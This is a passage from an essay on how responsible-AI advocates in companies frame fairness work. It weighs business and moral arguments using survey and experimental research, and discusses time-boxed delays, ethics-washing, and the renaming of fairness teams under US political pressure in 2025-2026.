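Sonenshein and Ashford later helped to test that belief in *The money or the morals?* (Mayer et al., 2019), which reports three surveys and an experiment on economic and moral language. The researchers counted an employee as successful if a manager then devoted time, money, other resources or attention to the social issue the employee had raised.

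One survey asked 141 working adults about times they had raised a social issue with management. The issues included local charities, disaster relief, and race and gender at work, according to Rice Business' *Cause And Effect*. Employees reported the most success when they used moral language and presented the issue as a good fit with the organisation's values and mission. Mayer says in Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* that almost half of the participants had raised such an issue. If the 141 include those who had not, the result depends on only about 70 people.

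These employees were also judging their own success. Another survey addressed that problem by questioning 88 pairs of employees and the managers they had tried to convince. The employees reported how far they had "used values to help sell the issue", made a business case and linked the issue to the company's mission. The managers rated how persuasive the employees had been and whether the organisation had acted. Again, moral language worked best when employees also linked the issue to the company's mission, and neither moral nor economic language worked as well alone.

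Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of moral language depends on whether the issue fits the company's mission. In an invented example, managers rate employees' persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Moral language raises the average from 5.3 to 5.7 when the issue fits the mission, but lowers it from 5.3 to 5.2 when it doesn't. Mayer thinks moral language without fit might backfire because it draws attention to how little the issue has to do with the company's main work. Rice Business gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which is easier to sell to managers at a water utility than at a paper mill.

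The real effects may not have been much larger. The scale on a results chart in Mayer's (2016) presentation slides runs only from 5 to 6, so no two groups differ by more than a point. Mayer also mentions five studies in the slides, one more than in the published paper.

### The experiment pointed the other way

In the experiment, 170 adults imagined that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had suggested a green technology. They read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. This time the economic argument did better than the moral one.

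Mayer and colleagues still count the experiment as support for their hypothesis, which is mainly about moral language that fits the organisation's values. Both results could be true if linking the moral argument to the company's values made it more persuasive, but still less persuasive overall than the economic argument. Even so, an advocate who has heard only that "morals beat money" should know that the economic argument was more persuasive in the one study where the researchers chose the arguments.

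Employees in the surveys chose their own words, which Sonenshein's earlier research suggests could distort the results. If people save moral language for sympathetic managers, it will seem to work well even if it makes no difference. For example, if sympathetic managers agree to 80% of requests and unsympathetic ones to 30%, whatever the employee says, moral language used only with sympathetic managers will have an 80% success rate.

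| | Requests to sympathetic managers | Requests to unsympathetic managers | Managers who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral language | 80 | 20 | 64 + 6 = 70 |
| Business language | 20 | 80 | 16 + 24 = 40 |

Moral language succeeds 70% of the time and business language 40%, although neither affects the outcome. P11's experience could have the same explanation, since an experienced advocate presumably has a good idea of which colleagues will respond to a moral appeal and uses one on them.

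The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants weren't supervisors at that company, so agreeing had no consequences for them. Mayer suggests that they may have answered the way they thought managers ought to decide, with profit in mind. Real managers may be more open to moral arguments than people playing managers, though their budgets and deadlines could make them less open.

### The business case for diversity

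Advocates of responsible AI argue that it will help the business, much as companies have argued for diversity. Georgeac and Rattan (2023), in *The Business Case for Diversity Backfires*, studied how the business case for diversity affects the people companies hope to attract.

The researchers first used an algorithm to classify what Fortune 500 companies said about diversity. A little over 80% made a business case, which presents diversity as good for the company's performance, and about 1% made a fairness case, according to the Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity*. London Business School's *The hidden dangers of the business case for diversity* gives an example of a fairness case: "We value diversity because it is the right thing to do."

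Georgeac and Rattan then ran five experiments in which people read a company's statement and said how far they would expect to belong there.

| Participants | Result |
|---|---|
| 151 LGBTQ+ professionals | Expected to belong less after the business case than after the fairness case, and so felt less attracted to the company |
| 371 job seekers in science and technology | The same result for women, but not for men |
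| 509 participants, in a study of women in science and technology | The same result, with evidence that worry about their social identity caused it |
| 480 African American students | Expected to belong less after the business case than after the fairness case or no justification |
| 1,019 participants, including white people | The same result for African American students after a much smaller change in wording |

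Georgeac's explanation, quoted in Carrier Management, is that a business case ties people's identities to the work the company expects from them. A woman who reads that women bring a valuable perspective may wonder whether her colleagues will judge everything she does as a woman's contribution.

The fairness case was also threatening, though about half as much as the business case, according to a press release that SciTechDaily reprinted. Rattan therefore advises companies to talk about diversity without justifying it. Among majority groups, the business case didn't put off men looking for technical jobs, but it did seem to threaten white participants. Georgeac thought this discrepancy needed more research.

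These experiments measured what people expected from a company they had only read about, not whether they applied for a job or stayed in one. *How to Talk About Diversity With Employees to Achieve Your Company's Objectives*, by Catalyst, a non-profit that works on women's careers, has some evidence about current employees. It reports that they are more likely to feel included and intend to stay when their organisation emphasises fairness over the business case.

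Other research has found better results for the business case, or for messages close to it. *Happy Talk*, a paper on how leaders justify diversity, describes earlier studies in which telling employees that diversity is valuable often reduced discrimination and increased support for diversity programmes. But Williams found in *The Social Psychology of Inclusion* that common diversity messages increased bias against racial minorities. The effect probably depends on the audience, and a statement could win over existing staff but still discourage the people it is about.

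### Who else hears the argument

Georgeac and Rattan's findings are about whether people feel they belong at a company. A product manager who is deciding whether to delay a launch isn't considering that question, so the findings are little help in predicting whether a business argument for responsible AI will persuade that manager. They are more relevant to other people who hear the argument.

An advocate might say that the company should fix the dictation app that makes more mistakes with some accents because those speakers amount to 30,000 users. An engineer with one of those accents could reasonably conclude that the company would leave the fault alone if there were fewer people like them. Seven of Wang and colleagues' sixteen participants said that RAI work often falls to people from marginalised groups, so a business argument could put off some of the advocate's most committed allies.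 Nobody has tested this, and an advocate may be able to avoid the problem by making the financial argument privately to the person who controls the budget.

Mayer and colleagues' findings are closer to the advocate's situation because they concern managers and resources. But a manager who agrees to support disaster relief commits some of the company's money and attention to a problem it didn't cause, while one who agrees to fix a biased model accepts that their own product is at fault and may have to miss a deadline.

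Moral language seemed to work through guilt. Mayer and colleagues found that it made managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing, but found no similar support for the idea that it inspired them to help others. Guilt may be useful when managers can relieve it by giving money, but when the problem is in their own product, they might find it easier to deny that anything is wrong. An executive in Duran and colleagues' study took an argument about customers as an accusation of racism and rejected it, so even a business argument can sound like a moral one to somebody who feels responsible.

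### Experiments with arguments about AI

In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz tested arguments about AI itself. They ran two studies, each with about 500 American adults who had management experience. Participants read one case about using AI to hire people and another about using it to approve loans, and decided whether to recommend the AI. In both cases the AI treated groups unequally.

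In one study, participants read one of two opinion pieces, or neither, before their second case. One piece argued that companies should avoid AI because it can't be free of bias. The other argued that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces.

The piece against AI lowered recommendations to adopt it by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a manager from the 50th percentile of enthusiasm to about the 39th. The piece in favour of algorithms raised recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations.

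The ethical argument against AI also made managers think lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely (by 0.19 standard deviations). This makes it hard to distinguish moral arguments from business ones by their effects.

Managers who rejected the AI were choosing the less fair option, because Cowgill and colleagues took their cases from research in which the existing human process was more unequal than the algorithm. Managers who had read that bias was inescapable were still less keen on the AI when told to imagine that engineers would spend six months working on the problem. An advocate who wants engineers to do that work should be careful not to suggest that bias can't be fixed.

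In the other study, managers read an expert's report for or against the AI. Some read a plain version by a sociologist, and others read a version by a physicist that repeated the same points in mathematical notation. The mathematical version lowered recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the report was critical and raised them by a further 0.27 when it was favourable. Since this effect required no new arguments, an advocate's opponents could use the same technique.

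Getting engineers to do the work may not require a long argument. Cowgill and colleagues mention a separate field experiment in which simple reminders about bias were among the most effective ways to get engineers to make a hiring algorithm fairer.

### What the newer experiments compare

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared business and moral arguments for responsible AI on the people who would have to agree to the work. The closest in wording is *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), which includes questions about whether responsible AI is morally right, a good financial investment or good for the country. It put those questions to language models, though, and their answers can't show what a manager with a launch date would do.

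In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,000 managers in the US and UK to watch a video about AI's productivity benefits, one about AI replacing workers, or an unrelated one. The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a larger effect than Cowgill and colleagues' opinion pieces had. The managers may have been concerned about their staff, but they may also have been worried about their own jobs. *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers’ Ethical Decision-Making* reports that showing managers a risk score for an AI system can make them less likely to make an unethical decision, which suggests that non-financial numbers can support ethical aims.

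In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts. Three were warnings about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The experts' opinions changed little, and the changes did not differ significantly between the texts, although the experts liked the one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell best.

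Field's study was too small to show that the choice of argument makes no difference. Only 87 of the 111 experts got past the reading, about 22 for each text. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Field would have needed about 200 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.28, the largest effect on recommendations in Cowgill and colleagues' study of opinion pieces.

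### Moral arguments that fit the company

The practitioner interviews give some support to the idea that a moral argument needs to fit the organisation. P5, who made the pitch about data at the manufacturer, usually started by reminding people of a value they had, or ought to have, and recommended ways to live up to it. P10 worked in a country where people rarely change jobs, and thought that their sense of right and wrong became tied to the company's, which made them put ethics first. Nine of the sixteen participants mentioned people's own goodness when asked why companies adopt RAI.

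P11 described both appealing to people's morals and connecting RAI to a chief executive's stated belief in rigour and quality. P11 didn't say whether the moral appeals that worked were the ones that fitted the company's values. If they were, P11's experience agrees with Mayer and colleagues' surveys.

Many people who build AI may not think about ethical problems with AI in moral terms. In interviews for *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), many practitioners approached these problems through the law, company policy or ordinary business practice. Others reasoned from moral responsibility and wanted to hold AI to higher standards, often ones that went beyond "responsible". *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* found a similar split among managers, some of whom saw AI governance as a matter of principle and others as a way to achieve business goals. An advocate can often tell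 which approach someone takes by asking how they would handle a particular case.

How well an argument fits also depends on the company's goals. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation* describes research on companies that behave unethically with AI for their own benefit. Those that aimed to avoid risk felt that their behaviour conflicted with this goal, and often emphasised responsible AI more as a result. Those that aimed for rapid growth felt less conflict, so a moral argument may be least effective in companies under the most pressure to launch.

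### A test with real managers

A large company could run its own experiment. Suppose the advocates for the dictation app want a two-week delay to reduce its errors. They could ask for it in three ways.

| Argument | Wording |
|---|---|
| Business | "Fixing this would keep 30,000 users who will otherwise leave." |
| Moral | "It isn't right to launch an app that works so much worse for people with these accents." |
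| Moral, with fit | "We promise that anyone can write by speaking. It isn't right to launch until that is true for people with these accents." |

A single request can't show which version is best, but a company that reviews many products could write versions like these for each one and randomly assign one to the product manager. It should count how many teams do the work, since a manager can call a message persuasive and still launch without doing it.

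If 20% of teams did the work after one version of the message and 30% after another, the company would need about 290 managers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many managers, but Microsoft, which reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in a year, might. The company would also need to keep managers from comparing messages, perhaps by using the same version throughout a division, which would require even more managers.

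## When a reframing becomes a compromise

A business argument can get a company to act on a problem without getting it to do what the advocate wanted. For example, a bank that learns its credit model is unreliable for recent immigrants might simply lend to fewer of them. Two of the practitioners Wang and colleagues interviewed viewed compromise differently. P4, who worked in finance, questioned whether responsible AI (RAI) and usefulness conflict. P5, the advocate at the manufacturer, accepted compromises because people would otherwise ignore the RAI team.

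### P4 and a wider idea of value

When people saw a conflict between responsible AI and usefulness, P4 asked, "why is this a compromise?" P4 attributed the perceived conflict to "a failure of imagination", asked whether the company was going to hurt people in the process, and called for "a shift in how we think about value".

Part of this is the practical claim that teams assume a conflict before looking for a way around it. Adding rent payments to a credit model might make it both fairer and more accurate, but a data scientist who assumes that fairness reduces accuracy won't try it.

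P4 also seems to claim that a company should count harm to people against a product's value. Suppose a product earns $1 million and does $3 million worth of damage to people who can't sue. The company's accounts show a success, but by that measure the product is a failure, and preventing the damage is part of making something worth selling. An advocate whose company thinks this way no longer has to translate every harm into lost revenue.

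This requires much more of the audience than utility reframing, which leaves their goals unchanged. A product manager may agree with P4 and still have a revenue target to meet. P4 knew this, and said that RAI teams often have to steer towards "the more ethical path of least resistance".

The practical claim also has limits, because some fixes cost more than they earn, however hard people look for a cheaper one. An advocate who has promised there is never a conflict will be in trouble when one arises.

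### P5's steering wheel

P5's team was "not in the business of saying 'stop'" and tried to steer other teams instead. The best argument for this approach is that most advocates have little power. If they tell a team to stop, the team can launch anyway and not ask for advice again.

Suppose a company has 20 product teams, each about to cause the same amount of harm. If the advocate usually says "stop", four teams ask for advice and remove all of their harm, which cuts the total by 20%. If the advocate suggests improvements instead, as P5 does, 15 teams ask and each removes 30% of its harm, which cuts the total by 22.5%. P5's approach prevents slightly more harm overall, even though no product ends up as safe as the four in the first case.

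The comparison changes if somebody can stop a product whether or not its team wants advice. Suppose one product would do as much harm as the other 19 together. Stopping that one would prevent half of all the harm, more than twice what steering could be expected to prevent. So P5's approach makes sense for someone who can't stop a launch, but it is a poor reason not to want the power to do so.

P5 said "You're never going to reach the radical thing that you want to reach," but thought the compromise was still better than what would happen otherwise. P5 could always "annoy people with paperwork" to apply some pressure. Wang and colleagues comment that compromises like these can be demoralising and feel like accepting the status quo.

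### P12's fixed delay

P12, from the social media company, had found a compromise called a "time-box". The product team agrees to delay its launch by a set number of weeks and must show during that time that it is making an effort on RAI. In return, it knows exactly when the delay will end. This matters because a manager who might accept four weeks has good reason to refuse a delay that lasts until the advocate is satisfied.

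Unlike P5's steering, the time-box delays a launch. But it only requires the team to make an effort, not to achieve a particular result. The team could work hard for four weeks, reduce a speech recogniser's mistakes from 40 words in every 100 to 30, and launch a product that is still useless to the people it misunderstands. Wang and colleagues point out that effort is hard to enforce, and that after the launch it is no comfort to users who suffer the consequences.

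An advocate could strengthen the deal by agreeing at the start what will happen if the team hasn't fixed the problem in time. The team might launch without the faulty feature, or name someone who must finish the work by a certain date. This promise will probably be easier to get before the four weeks start than on the last day.

### What the market allows

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, argue that the problem extends beyond individual compromises. They draw on their own fieldwork and on interviews with 17 "ethics owners", their term for people from large technology companies who were responsible for ethics or had made it a personal mission.

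They found that ethics owners work among colleagues who share three beliefs. The first is meritocracy, the belief that people who have succeeded in technology did so on ability, which makes them seem qualified to judge ethical questions too. The second is technological solutionism, the belief that social problems are technical ones. The third is market fundamentalism, the belief that a free market will reward the best solutions.

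Market fundamentalism matters most for utility reframing. Outside criticism leads a company to appoint an ethics owner, who then needs colleagues' help. A senior research leader said that if a process is "a roadblock that has no value, people literally won't do it". The ethics owner therefore proposes only what won't hurt profits, and may in time stop considering anything else. By then the company has an ethics programme, but nobody in it questions the business practices that outsiders criticised.

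One pitch about data or product quality does little damage of this kind, but hundreds of them could change how colleagues judge later requests. If every request for fairness work comes with a revenue estimate, managers will expect one, and a request without an estimate will look unfinished.

A business argument can also do harm outside the company. P8 told Wang and colleagues that if companies don't act voluntarily, they will probably face stricter requirements. Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard people at Silicon Valley events describe ethics as a way to stave off regulation. An advocate might get executives to approve a review process by telling them it will help prevent a law. But the law would have applied to competitors too, and a later chief executive couldn't have abolished it to save money, as they could the review process.

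Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Metcalf and colleagues also accept that there are good reasons to present ethics as a manageable problem, because it gets engineers and managers to take part. One of their interviewees had turned the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guideline that could help a profit-seeking company turn away problematic clients.

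### Surface compliance and ethics-washing

In the review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners warn that arguments from profit tend to produce superficial compliance. The review also cites a study of companies that adopted ethical practices only where these suited their business incentives.

Many practitioners share this view, but nobody has compared how profit arguments and other arguments turn out at similar companies. *Owning Ethics* is also one of the studies behind the warning, so the two sources are not independent. Cause and effect are hard to separate too, because a company that cares only about profit will attract arguments about profit and will probably do the minimum whatever anyone says. Some of the box-ticking described in the review came from a lack of time and staff, which a moral argument wouldn't fix by itself.

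Deng and colleagues cite researchers who took the opposite view in 2022 and wanted the long-term financial value of RAI to become a core part of company strategy.

The extreme form of surface compliance is ethics-washing, in which the effort is only for show. One way to recognise it is to look at how a company handles faults that outsiders don't know about. According to Metcalf and colleagues, companies don't address the biases their own researchers find until someone challenges the product in public. An engineer told them that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

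P5 would reply that the alternative is often nothing. Some of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees felt the same about their own flawed procedures: "at least it's something". This is a strong reply when the compromise helps people. But advocates can only guess what they would get without compromising, and they may underestimate it. In the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, moral language tied to the company's mission did better than business language alone, so some advocates who settle for a business case may be giving up an argument that would have got them more.

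P8 had a different answer and saw some good in a show of responsibility, because it can make room for more of the same, and some of what follows may be real action. P8 also mentioned executives who avoid RAI because they don't want to set a precedent that others will hold them to. If executives worry about that, public commitments must have some force. Wang and colleagues add the conditions that companies mustn't gain from empty statements or suffer too much for honest attempts that fail. They call their list of strategies perhaps "more of a patch than a treatment", but worth using as long as it doesn't get in the way of bigger changes.

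### Four changes to one request

An advocate deciding whether to accept a company's offer can compare it with the original request. The company may have changed only the wording, or it may have changed the remedy, chosen to address a different harm, or ruled out the option of not building the product.

Suppose a company sells a speech recogniser that gets 40 words in 100 wrong for 50,000 users with speech impairments. A proper fix would cut this to 10. A feature that adapts to a user's voice after an hour of reading aloud would cut it to 25. A milder fault affects a million other users, for whom the recogniser gets 5 words in 100 wrong when it could get 3 wrong.

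| | Cost | Earnings | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix for the 50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Reading aloud for an hour | $40,000 | $60,000 | +$20,000 |
| Fix for the million | $200,000 | $300,000 | +$100,000 |

**Only the words change.** The advocate says that the recogniser fails 50,000 customers instead of saying that it is unfair to people with speech impairments, much as Kate avoids the word "fairness". This gives nothing up, because the advocate still wants the same fix for the same people. The fix is still unprofitable. The company would lose $50,000, or one dollar for each person it helps, and the advocate may do best to say so. One dollar a person is a small price for a product that works, and arguing this is more honest than inflating the $150,000 until the fix appears to pay for itself.

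**The remedy changes.** The company offers the reading feature because it makes money. The feature helps, but it shifts much of the work to users, who would spend 50,000 hours reading aloud if they all took part. The recogniser would still get a quarter of their words wrong afterwards. P5 might reasonably accept this compromise, but it becomes a bad one if the company then considers the problem solved. The advocate should therefore ask for a record that the original fault has not been fixed.

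**The company chooses a different harm to fix.** It decides to fix the milder fault instead. Somebody with no interest in profit could prefer this, because if everyone dictates 1,000 words a week, it prevents 20 million mistakes a week, while the proper fix for the 50,000 prevents 15 million. But correcting two extra words in 100 is a nuisance, while a person who can't type and can't use the recogniser may be unable to write to a doctor. Advocates can tell whether money made the decision by asking themselves whether they would still choose the milder fault if both fixes earned the same.

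**The reframing leaves out refusal.** An employer now offers $2 million a year to use the recogniser to score job applicants on how fluently they speak. Every argument the advocate has made so far is about making the recogniser better, and a better recogniser would be more precise in marking down people who stammer. To protect them, the advocate has to say the company shouldn't sell this product at all.

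Critics can apply P4's phrase to advocates who argue only from utility. These advocates may also suffer from a failure of imagination, and no longer be able to picture a company deciding not to build a product. Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports that Emanuel Moss, who worked on *Owning Ethics*, said at a seminar that many of the most stubborn social effects of technology come from "products that work exactly as intended". P4's question of whether the company is going to hurt people leaves room for refusing to build such products, while P5's steering wheel metaphor leaves very little.

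Advocates also have few examples of refusal to learn from, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. Stanford HAI mentions one that became public, Google's Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google eventually abandoned it, but that doesn't show that an ethical argument was the reason.

### New names under political pressure

Since 2025, political pressure in the United States has given companies a reason to change how they describe fairness work. In March 2025, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies about past efforts to "advance equity" in AI, according to The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025). The Commerce Department's standards branch dropped "responsible AI" and AI fairness from an invitation to outside researchers and asked them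 to work on "reducing ideological bias", according to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*.

In July, President Trump signed an order that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order counts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as such bias. A company that sells to the government therefore has a financial reason to avoid DEI language, and perhaps DEI work as well. An advocate who had always justified fairness by what it earned would now face the same financial argument against fairness.

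Google provides the clearest example of new wording. In early 2025 it replaced terms such as "marginalised communities" and "underrepresented groups" on its responsible AI team's web page with more neutral language, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the edit. The timing fits political pressure, and Google was also cutting back its diversity programmes, but the edit alone isn't enough to tell why Google made it or whether the team's work changed.

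Google also deleted a section headed "applications we will not pursue" from its AI principles, which had ruled out weapons and surveillance. TechCrunch's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* reports that, when asked, the company pointed to a blog post about companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". It isn't clear how much politics influenced the deletion. It matters regardless, because an employee who wants Google to refuse such a project can no longer quote the company's own list. The deletion also shows a weakness in P8's argument, since a company can withdraw a commitment that has become inconvenient.

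A new name isn't always a response to politics. OpenAI has long preferred to talk about safety rather than ethics. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied 424 articles on its website from December 2015 to July 2025 and found "ethics" or a closely related word in only 16. The articles from 2024, before the pressure described above, mentioned "safe" or "safety" 687 times and ethics seven times.

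Whether the work has survived is much harder to establish. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025), which mainly reports a survey of practitioners, says that many companies scaled down or rebranded their DEI and responsible AI programmes, often under economic or political pressure. It gives no count of these companies, and it treats the two kinds of programme together, though a company may cut one and keep the other. Hyrynsalmi, Sánchez-Gordón and colleagues (2025), in *The Tech DEI Backlash*, looked at ten leading software companies in February 2025 and found some reducing or renaming their DEI programmes and others keeping or defending them. But changes to DEI programmes don't establish whether responsible AI work has survived, because a company can drop a hiring target and still test its speech recogniser on different accents.

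Cuts to RAI teams also began before the political pressure did. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all reduced theirs during that period's layoffs, which also saw Microsoft close its Ethics and Society team. A team that is smaller in 2026 may therefore have shrunk for reasons unrelated to political pressure.

Two later cases suggest that the work can continue in some form. Microsoft still calls the work responsible AI and still reviews products before release, though it isn't clear how many of those reviews look at fairness. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from its AI laboratory to the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent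 and worse at spotting risks in new models. The report doesn't attribute the move to political pressure. The team still exists, but its new managers may want it to do different work.

Renaming fairness work as safety could also change which harms get attention. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) examined 69,290 papers from ten research conferences and found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

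Some of this gap comes from the method. A language model sorted each paper into a single category, and its instructions listed discrimination under ethics, so a paper about a racist chatbot would tend to count as ethics even if it was presented as safety research. The papers also describe research, not company projects. But Silva notes a similar pattern in the frameworks AI developers publish to explain which dangers would make them hold a model back. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale."

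An advocate whose fairness team becomes a safety team could ask for a clause like NVIDIA's in the new team's rules. Before the name changes, it would also help to list the tests the old team ran and the faults it had not yet fixed. A year later, anyone at the company could check how many of those tests are still run and who has to fix the problems they find.
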